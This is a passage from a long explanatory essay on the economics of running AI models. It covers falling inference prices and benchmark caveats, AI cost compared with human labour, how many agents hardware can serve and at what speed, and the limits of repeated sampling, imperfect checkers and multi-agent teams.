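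Much of the difference comes from switching models. If a company builds a product on one model and never changes it, the price it pays falls 7% a year. To get close to a 13-fold fall, it must keep moving to the cheapest model that is good enough. In the MIT data, too, the estimated fall was only 1.2-fold a year across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, including those that were poor value.

Switching explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest token from a model above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The rest of the gap probably comes from newer models that need fewer tokens for the same answer, as on FrontierMath, and from scores that models had only just reached.

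### Subsidies and flattering benchmarks

AI companies lose money, and their investors cover the losses. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that falling prices may therefore partly reflect subsidies. But a subsidy that always covers the same share of costs does not change how fast prices fall. To cut prices 13-fold in a year through subsidies alone, a company that began by charging its full costs would have to end the year charging 8% of them. On GPQA-Diamond, open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices overall, which also suggests that subsidies are not the main cause. On AIME they fell less than half as fast, so pricing decisions may explain more of the decline there.

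The benchmarks are a bigger problem because they can overstate how useful a small model is. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. A small model that matches last year's best score may therefore be a poor replacement for last year's best model. If so, the price of equally useful work has fallen less than the price of achieving that score.

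Models may also have seen some of the test questions during training. Zhu found patterns consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one of his methods it reduced the estimated price fall from 59% a year to 32%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, so it can be badly wrong even when the ranking is right.

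None of these studies gives the cost per successful task. Another reader of Roodman and Bye, who posts as Mira, pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. Zhu did estimate a quality-adjusted price per completed task, but his margins of error are so wide that the price could have risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it applied to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's study, so they cannot be used to test its 13-fold figure.

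### Whether the hardest tasks are becoming unaffordable

A given benchmark score gets cheaper to reach over time, but each new record tends to cost more. The MIT team found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case they cite from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) explains that reasoning models do better the more a user spends on them, and that whatever level they reach then quickly becomes cheap.

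AI's ability to compete with people on cost depends on the cost ratio, which is the inference cost of completing a task divided by what a human would be paid to do it. A higher cost per attempt does not necessarily raise this ratio, because the tasks are also getting longer. If a model takes on tasks three times as long and each attempt costs three times as much, it remains just as cheap compared with a person. If the ratio rises towards one, AI will become able to do jobs that nobody would pay to have it do.

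Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) argued that this might be happening. METR had published a chart showing how each model's 50% time horizon grew with spending per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a human would need. He then looked on each model's curve for the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

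A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the chart. At their sweet spots, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. They cost far more near their limits, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 reached $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, while still failing half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates based on the older o1 and might be several times too high.

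In 2026 a critic of Ord's method calculated the ratio of AI cost to human cost directly from METR's records of individual attempts. For each model, the critic took the successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, multiplied the tokens used by its price per token, and divided by the human cost. For recent frontier models, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks a model completed, the ratio was no higher for longer ones than for shorter ones.

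The two results differ so much because Ord's calculation uses a spending limit, the most a model may spend on any one task. Suppose a model always uses $1 of tokens for each hour a human would need, and its 50% horizon is two hours. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so it partly depends on occasional successes at eight-hour tasks. The model can complete those tasks only if the limit is at least $8. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the true rate.

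For GPT-5, the median successful attempt at a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, but the model needed a spending limit of more than $10 to show a horizon of that length. Across the models the critic checked, the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. An error that varies so much between models can create or hide a trend, so the critic's objection undermines Ord's conclusion about rising costs as well as the $350 figure.

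The critic also asked how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend much. This version of the horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 0.5

With no limit on cost, the horizon doubled about every three months after 2024. With limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. Tight limits ruled out some models, but others reached nearly the same horizons cheaply.

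The critic's calculation also has a selection problem. It covers only successful attempts, and models probably succeed most often at tasks that are cheap for them. A model is likely to fail at a long task that would have taken it a huge number of tokens, so the 3% figure excludes that task. When the critic included failures, the ratio rose for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive, but hardly changed for most others.

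Ord's conclusion probably holds only if the bias is enormous. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success, so if both cost the same, the tokens for each success come to 6% of the human cost. For that figure to reach 100%, a failed attempt would have to cost more than 30 times as much as a successful one. The critic has the stronger argument about METR's tasks. But METR scores those tasks automatically, so the 6% excludes the cost of checking, which in many jobs would be higher than the cost of the tokens.

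Epoch AI instead pointed out that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. Even if the first model to do a task is too expensive, later ones soon do it for less. In Epoch's example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, it drops to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. High costs would then delay the use of a new capability by a year or two. Ord also expected costs to fall after a model's release, but he feared that the wait would grow longer with each generation.

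### When a price cut matters more than reliability

Suppose that a person charges $120 for a task. An attempt by a model costs $4, close to the 3% in METR's data, and checking the result costs $20. As in the earlier $100 example, the person does the task if the model fails, so at a success rate of p the expected cost is

attempt + check + (1 − p) × human cost

At 50% success, this comes to $4 + $20 + $60, or $84. Making the attempt ten times cheaper lowers the total only to $80.40, because the attempt was only $4 of it. Raising the success rate to 90% lowers the total to $36. Halving the cost of checking would save $10, which is more than the $4 saved by making the model free.

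The result is very different if each attempt costs $200, as it might with a new model that reasons at great length:

| | Attempt costs $4 | Attempt costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | $84.00 | $280 |
| 50% success, attempt ten times cheaper | $80.40 | $100 |
| 90% success, same price | $36.00 | $232 |
| 90% success, attempt ten times cheaper | $32.40 | $52 |

At $200 an attempt, the employer should give the task to the person, because even a model that never failed would cost $220 with checking. A tenfold price cut, however, would make the model $20 cheaper than the person, even at its original success rate. With these numbers, the price cut saves more than the gain in reliability if an attempt costs more than about $53, and less if it costs less than that.

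At 50% success, the model starts to save money once an attempt costs less than $40, a fifth of the original price. If prices fall fivefold a year, the low end of the MIT range, that takes a year. At Roodman's average rate, it takes less than eight months. So a capability whose only problem is its price may become worth using fairly soon, even if the best models don't improve. Waiting for lower prices gains almost nothing when an attempt already costs $4.

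Retrying a failed task costs $24, including the check, and saves $120 if it succeeds, so a retry is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 20%. If failures at the $4 task were purely random, retrying until the model succeeded would cost $48 on average. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $40.80, a saving of 15%, compared with 4% when the model gets only one try. But if the model failed because it misunderstood the task, another attempt will probably waste another $24.

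### Why bills rise while prices fall

A company's AI bill is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. If the price falls tenfold while use grows thirtyfold, the bill triples. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) estimates that a given level of ability became about 30 times cheaper in a year, and it connects the possibility of higher bills at lower prices to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use engines for more things. Cheaper tokens likewise make it worthwhile to have a model read every contract a company has signed, which nobody would have paid a person to do.

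Each task also uses more tokens than before, partly because of reasoning models. An agent may go through 20 to 100 rounds of work on one task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. It may reread much of its earlier work in each round, which adds to the cost. Many users also move to the newest and most expensive model when it comes out, so they don't benefit from the falling price of older abilities.

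By the middle of 2026, several large companies were complaining about the result. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its employees (Rogelberg, *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*). Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after using leaderboards to encourage employees to adopt them. Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the tool had become too popular too quickly. In October, Epoch AI's Elliot Stewart said OpenAI's own spending on AI coding was soaring.

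These reports are consistent with a cost ratio of 3%, because they compare the bill with a different quantity. The cost ratio divides the bill for a task by what a person would charge for the same task. Catanzaro compares his team's entire computing bill with the pay of the people on the team. At a ratio of 3%, a team's bill for agents would match its payroll once the agents did about 33 times as much work as its staff could. A deep-learning team also needs a great deal of computing for its experiments, whether people or agents run them. His remark therefore does not show that a person would have done the same work for less.

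Such spending can still be wasteful. The work agents do may not be worth what a person would have charged for it, and a leaderboard that rewards use encourages employees to run agents on tasks nobody needs. Flat subscriptions have a similar effect, because another attempt costs the user nothing. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, says these subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users, and expects providers to charge by use instead. Heavy users could then face higher bills even as the cost of running the models continues to fall.

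## How many instances the hardware can run

The supply of chips limits how much work AI can do, however much customers are willing to pay. Researchers have used two methods to estimate how many AI workers the hardware could support, and both give enormous numbers. One multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents that fit on each, which gives the number of agents that can run at once. The other divides the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens that match a day of human work, which gives the equivalent number of human workers.

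### Agents per chip and tokens per day

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which passes data to the processor very quickly, and the supply of this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) therefore projects memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculates how many chips they would allow, measured in units of Nvidia's GB300. It then multiplies that count by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

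Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, who each work about 40. The chips could supply the hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The number of agents depends heavily on the model. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese open-weight model, they could support 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, about one for every person alive. The number also varies between frontier models. Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, gives only 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, in the lower part of the frontier range.

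These figures assume that every chip runs agents day and night, but developers also need chips for training and experiments. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware. In a separate calculation, they assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier estimate falls to the hours worked by about 30 to 140 million employees.

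Chan and colleagues started from tokens instead. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. For a day of human research they used results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division is simple:

10^13 tokens per day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that the figure for tokens per researcher-day could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

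The 500,000 tokens per workday is the less reliable number in the division. A model can write that many tokens in eight hours without getting as much done as an expert would in a day, and newer models may need more tokens or fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long software task. As a rough check, eight such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same 10 trillion tokens would supply only 1.3 to 12.5 million workers. Epoch's 2025 calculation, whose method Chan and colleagues follow, gave 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That interval is so wide that the method can show little more than that the number of workers is large.

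The figures of 20 million and 140 to 700 million can't be used to check each other, because the first is for a single company's present capacity and the second is for chips shipped worldwide over three years. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so a worldwide total overstates what any one of them could deploy.

The two methods also differ in whether they account for speed. An instance that writes 20 tokens a second without pausing produces 1.7 million tokens a day, or about three and a half researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. At that speed, fewer than 6 million instances would equal their 20 million researchers. At 60 tokens a second, 2 million would be enough. Epoch counts an instance as 4.2 employees at any speed, because it counts only hours.

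An hour of agent time can replace anywhere from none to much more than an hour of human work, depending on how fast the agent is and how often it succeeds. For example, an agent that attempts a task that takes a person an hour, finishes each attempt in ten minutes, and succeeds half the time does three hours of human work every hour. Even when agents can do the work, the total output depends on how well people can divide that work among them, which the next section covers.

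### What limits the number on each chip

A model's parameters take up a fixed amount of memory, and all the agents on a chip can share them. Each agent also needs its own memory for a key-value cache, or KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model reads or writes so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the context, the text the agent is working with. A coding agent's context includes the files it has opened, the output of its tools and much of its own earlier work.

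Suppose a hypothetical chip has 100 gigabytes (GB) of memory and the model fills 20 GB. If each agent's cache needs 0.4 GB, the remaining 80 GB holds 200 agents. Doubling each agent's context length cuts that to 100. Using a model that fills 60 GB would also cut it from 200 to 100, because only 40 GB would be left for caches.

The chip may have to run fewer agents than fit in memory, because each additional agent slows the others. To produce the next token for everyone, it must read the parameters once and also read every agent's cache. If it can read 4,000 GB a second, and reading takes longer than the arithmetic, the speeds are:

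| Agents on the chip | Data read for each step | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 GB | 196 | 196 |
| 50 | 40 GB | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 60 GB | 67 | 6,700 |
| 200 | 100 GB | 40 | 8,000 |

A provider that promises each agent 100 tokens a second can run 50 agents on this chip, while one that promises 40 can run 200. Going from 50 agents to 200 raises total output by only 60%, so the increase in agents overstates the increase in work.

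AgentPerf, a test of AI hardware, measures this tradeoff on real systems. It replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). A session can last up to 200 turns. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens and reach about 131,000, though the system can reuse the cache for text it has already processed.

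The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the test uses speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Three-quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start producing output within ten seconds at the lowest target, five at the middle one and three at the highest. Artificial Analysis has since changed the main result from a maximum number of agents to a curve of total output against speed, as its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes. The curve is more useful for forecasting because a number of agents means little without their speed.

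Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in the first results, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200, an older Nvidia chip, ran 1.4. Per megawatt, the GB300 ran 61,400 agents and the H200 ran 2,600. The GB300's lead is about 41-fold per chip but 24-fold per megawatt, because it uses more power. The H200 probably ran so few agents because a large model nearly fills the memory of a small server. A GB300 system links 72 chips, so they can share a copy of the model and keep most of their memory for agents.

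The comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and says its setup may have more room for improvement. The power figures cover only the chips and their memory. A data centre also needs power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so it would run fewer agents per megawatt it draws.

At 57.5 agents per chip, Epoch's 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 33 million GB300s. Each of those chips would run only one to five frontier agents, so a forecaster who applied the AgentPerf result to Claude Fable 5 would overestimate the number of agents by a factor of more than ten.

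The time agents spend waiting for tools also complicates the count. AgentPerf's simulated tools usually respond in about a second and never take longer than five, but a real agent may wait an hour for an experiment. While it waits, the chip can work for other agents, but the waiting agent's cache still takes up memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how operators move caches to slower, more plentiful memory. With enough of this memory, operators can keep many more sessions open than the chips could run at once.

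### How fast capacity is growing

Forecasters often measure AI hardware by how many calculations it can do per second. That measure can miss much of the growth in the number of agents, because memory and the links between chips also limit how many can run. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced an index that takes all three into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with data on chip sales and reported that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

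So the average unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If both rates lasted another year, agent capacity would be 21 times its starting level after two years, and raw computing power seven times. But the 4.6-fold figure covers a single year, in which the new chips were unusually well suited to agents. Growth in raw computing power has a longer record. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

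Nvidia's next generation may keep agent capacity growing faster than computing power. In the company's own measurements, its Vera Rubin system did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The 30-fold figure is a maximum, and the gap may be much smaller at slower speeds. At a demanding speed, an older system may run almost no agents, which makes the ratio very large. World capacity also includes all the older chips still in use, so it grows more slowly than the best new chip improves.

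Better software lets the same chips run more instances of equal ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) took inference hardware to be growing 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running a model of fixed ability to be improving tenfold a year. If developers used all of this growth to run more instances, the number would rise 25-fold a year, or 625-fold in two years.

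More recent figures suggest a somewhat lower rate. Li's estimate for hardware is higher, at 4.6-fold a year, but a tenfold gain in efficiency looks too high, because falling prices partly reflect smaller profit margins, which don't help a chip run more agents. *The Price of Progress* attributed a gain of a little over threefold a year to better algorithms. Multiplying that by Li's estimate gives about 15-fold a year. Both this rate and the earlier one apply only to models of constant ability, and developers have so far used much of their new hardware for larger models and longer reasoning.

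### Trading numbers for speed

In the earlier example, the caches slow the chip down with each additional agent. Erdil begins with the simpler case of short contexts, where the caches are negligible and a provider can serve many sessions at once without slowing any of them. For each token, the chip must read all the parameters and do about two calculations per parameter. It can read the parameters once for the whole batch, the group of requests it processes together, but it must do the calculations separately for each session.

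Suppose that the 20 GB model has 20 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip can do 10^15 calculations a second. Reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds, and the calculations for one token in one session take 0.04 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce a token for each of 125 sessions in the time it takes to read the parameters once, which gives each session 200 tokens a second. Serving one session at that speed would cost 125 times as much per token. With more than 125 sessions, the calculations take longer than the reading, so every session slows down and tokens get no cheaper.

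To run faster than 200 tokens a second, the provider can spread the model over several chips, each of which reads only part of it. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in each of the model's layers, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. With a batch of 125 or fewer, Erdil's approximation is

time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

Here L is the number of layers, r the exchanges per layer (four in a standard design), h the time for one chip to pass data to the next (about a microsecond), and N the number of chips. M is the size of the model and B the rate at which one chip reads memory. The first term grows with the number of chips, while the second shrinks. If the example model has 50 layers and the provider owns 144 chips, it can choose among these arrangements:

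| Chips per copy of the model | Sessions at once | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 200 | 3.6 million |
| 4 | 4,500 | 606 | 2.7 million |
| 9 | 2,000 | 738 | 1.5 million |
| 16 | 1,125 | 661 | 0.7 million |

Moving from one chip to four triples the speed and raises the cost per token by only a third. Moving from four to nine increases speed by just 22% and nearly doubles the cost per token. Sessions are slower at 16 chips than at nine, because the exchanges between chips take more time than the extra chips save. The maximum speed for this model on these chips is about 740 tokens a second, however much a provider spends. Erdil calculates the frontier of best available choices, where a provider can get more speed only by paying more per token. For large models on many chips, he finds that the highest speed costs about three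 times the minimum per token.

Erdil compared this version of his model with real providers' speeds. The fastest service on ordinary Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, and about 400 with the smaller Llama 3 8B. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum he had calculated. His full model adds limits on how much data the chips can exchange.

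A forecast of the number of instances should therefore give their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The same hardware could instead run at least 50 million copies at human speed, and probably more, because producing tokens more slowly takes less computing power per token.

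### Trading numbers for longer thinking

A developer can also use its hardware to let each instance think for longer, or to train the model more so that it gives better answers without the extra thinking. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Using charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) found that 100 times more inference raised scores about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On that pattern, a tenfold increase in inference would raise scores about as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning.

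Longer thinking still isn't always the cheaper choice, because a developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Suppose reinforcement learning cost $10,000 and each task costs 10 cents to run. Scaling up training 10,000-fold would cost $100 million. Scaling up inference 100-fold would add $9.90 to every task, so training is cheaper above about 10 million tasks. This holds only while training runs are small. If the developer has already spent $100 million on reinforcement learning, another 10,000-fold increase would cost $1 trillion, and longer thinking may be the only option it can afford.

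The longer a model thinks about each task, the fewer tasks the hardware can handle. If each task needs 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many. Ord argued that reinforcement learning often has the same effect, because much of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. These longer chains require extra computation every time the model runs.

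In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepted that reinforcement learning increases the use of inference but argued that the extra cost of any particular ability soon shrinks. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as he estimated, they would offset a hundredfold increase in two to three years.

That is what a customer needs to know about cost, but hardware frees up more slowly than prices fall if part of the fall comes from thinner margins or cheaper chips. With algorithms improving a little over threefold a year, a fixed set of chips would need almost four years to handle as many tasks as before. If the stock of hardware also grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take less than two. Denain is probably right that a burden of this size on a given ability is temporary. But each new frontier model can bring a new burden, so the number of tasks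 the best model can handle may stay low even as last year's abilities become plentiful. An estimate for 2028 could differ a hundredfold depending on whether it counts the tasks the best model can handle or those that older abilities can handle.

### Splitting a tenfold budget

Suppose an organisation completes a million attempts at a task every day. Each attempt generates 100,000 output tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes about 33 minutes if the agent never waits for a tool, so about 23,000 instances are running at any moment. The organisation then gets ten times as much hardware of the same kind. The table compares several ways of using it, and the highest speed comes from the nine-chip arrangement above.

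| Use of the hardware | Attempts per day | Time per attempt | Instances running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1 million | 33 minutes | 23,000 |
| More attempts | 10 million | 33 minutes | 230,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens per attempt | 1 million | 5.6 hours | 230,000 |
| A model that needs ten times the computation per token | 1 million | 33 minutes | 23,000 |
| The highest speed, at 2.4 times the cost per token | 4.1 million | 9 minutes | 26,000 |
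| A split among all four | 2 million | 33 minutes | 46,000 |

In the split, the organisation chooses a larger model that needs twice the computation per token, and it uses twice as many tokens per attempt. It also doubles the speed, which in this example adds 25% to the hardware time per token. Each attempt then takes 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5 times as much hardware time, so ten times the hardware allows twice as many attempts. An attempt still takes 33 minutes, because the model produces twice as many tokens at twice the speed. Astra's fast mode doubles the speed for twice the price per token. If doubling the speed also doubled the hardware time per token, the organisation could make only 1.25 million attempts.

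The number of instances is a poor guide to what the organisation has gained. It could be running 230,000 instances because it is making ten times as many attempts, or because it is making the same number of attempts as before and thinking longer on each. An outside observer who counted sessions could not tell which.

The best use depends on the success rate. The split allows 2 million attempts a day and running more of the old model allows 10 million, so the split completes more tasks only if it raises the success rate more than fivefold. If the success rate on a hard task rose from 10% to 60%, the split would complete 1.2 million tasks a day, compared with 1 million for the old model. If the old model already succeeded 30% of the time, it would complete 3 million a day, more than the split could complete even if every attempt succeeded.

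## What more instances or faster instances achieve

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.02, this gives 18% for ten tries and 87% for 100, provided the tries are independent. An organisation with enough hardware for 100 instances could then get good results from a poor model. But if every instance solves the same 2% of problems and fails on the rest, 100 instances still solve only 2%. In an intermediate case, where the model has a 20% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the others, 100 tries will solve about 10% of them all.

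Someone also has to find the right answer among the 100. A person who cannot tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random still has a 2% chance of being right.

### What repeated attempts can do

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far repeated attempts could make up for weak models. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

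Some of the weakest models improved the most. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of programming-contest problems to solving 7.1% when given 10,000 attempts at each. Pythia, another family of small models, solved none of them even with that many attempts.

In the programming experiments, the benchmark's tests identified the successful attempts. A programmer fixing a new fault may have to write such a test first. Brown and colleagues had no automatic test for mathematical word problems, so they tried choosing the most common answer or the one a scoring model rated highest. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which these methods chose the right answer rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. When the model usually makes the same mistake, more attempts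 only make it more certain that the most common answer will be wrong.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the same published attempts to measure how far repeated tries are from being independent. Llama-3-8B solved the mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries, but it solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates, which limits how much adding a different model would have helped.

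### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checks sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose that a checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and that the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar shows that, as the number of tries grows, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

A model with a 2% success rate gets about 20 answers right and 980 wrong in 1,000 tries. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones passes 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. The table shows how much the checker's error rate matters for this model.

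| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Success with 100 tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

With the worst checker, allowing unlimited tries instead of 100 barely raises the success rate, while switching to a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers more than doubles it. A model that is right 30% of the time on its first try, with no checking, succeeds more often than the weaker model does with a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, however many tries the weaker model gets.

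Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real models. On one set of programming tasks, they generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model, kept those that passed the standard tests, and ran more thorough tests on them. Weaker models' solutions were more likely to pass the standard tests and fail the thorough ones. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing power.

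They also assigned a penalty to each accepted but faulty program. Even when computing was free, the best number of tries was often below ten. Early tries solve the easy tasks, so later tries are mostly on hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number of tries with a weak model could be zero.

Having more judges check an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges accepts 20% of bad answers, independently of the others, a majority vote accepts about 10%. If all three accept the same bad answers, the vote still accepts 20%. Real judges are often closer to the second case. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a mathematics test, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements lowered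 the best precision the system could reach on that test, but not on a set of science questions.

### Teams of agents

Instances can also work as a multi-agent system, dividing a task and exchanging messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers at the end. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent.

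| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Agents can divide up financial analysis, with one reading regulatory filings while another searches the news. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make an item in three steps: find the recipe, place the materials and craft it. Teams with a coordinator sent one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left one agent doing the necessary work. When the token budget is fixed, messages between agents also use tokens that could have gone to the task.

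Kim and colleagues concluded from their results that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The financial and planning results fit this rule, but they also fit the simpler explanation that only one of the tasks divides well. In web research, a single agent succeeded only 32% of the time, so the rule predicts a clear benefit, yet the best team gained three points and the worst lost 11. How well a task divides therefore seems to matter more than how often a single agent succeeds.

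*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) later tested the rule on customer service. The team consisted of a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better, it scored 13 and 22 points lower.

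Poor team design probably caused part of this loss. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it did exactly as instructed only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi acknowledge the flaw, and their result is better evidence about that team than about teams in general.

Both experiments mainly test the effect of splitting a fixed budget among several agents. A company with idle hardware would rather know what happens when it adds agents and lets the budget grow. Yang and Shi also tested this by removing the team's token limit. At best, the team matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

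Adding copies of one model can also make the answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as the team grew, while accuracy on tasks that mostly required knowledge held up with more agents. With the smallest models, every team did worse than a single agent. All these experiments used models far behind today's best, so they are weak evidence about large teams of stronger models.

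### Amdahl's law

Even a perfectly organised team can speed up only the part of a job that it can divide. Suppose a job takes one instance ten hours, and one of those hours is spent on steps that must be done in order, such as choosing the approach and assembling the result. A hundred instances can share the other nine hours of work and finish it in 5.4 minutes. The whole job then takes 65.4 minutes, 9.2 times faster than with one instance.

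The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, n instances need s + (1 − s) / n of the original time. The gain is therefore

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

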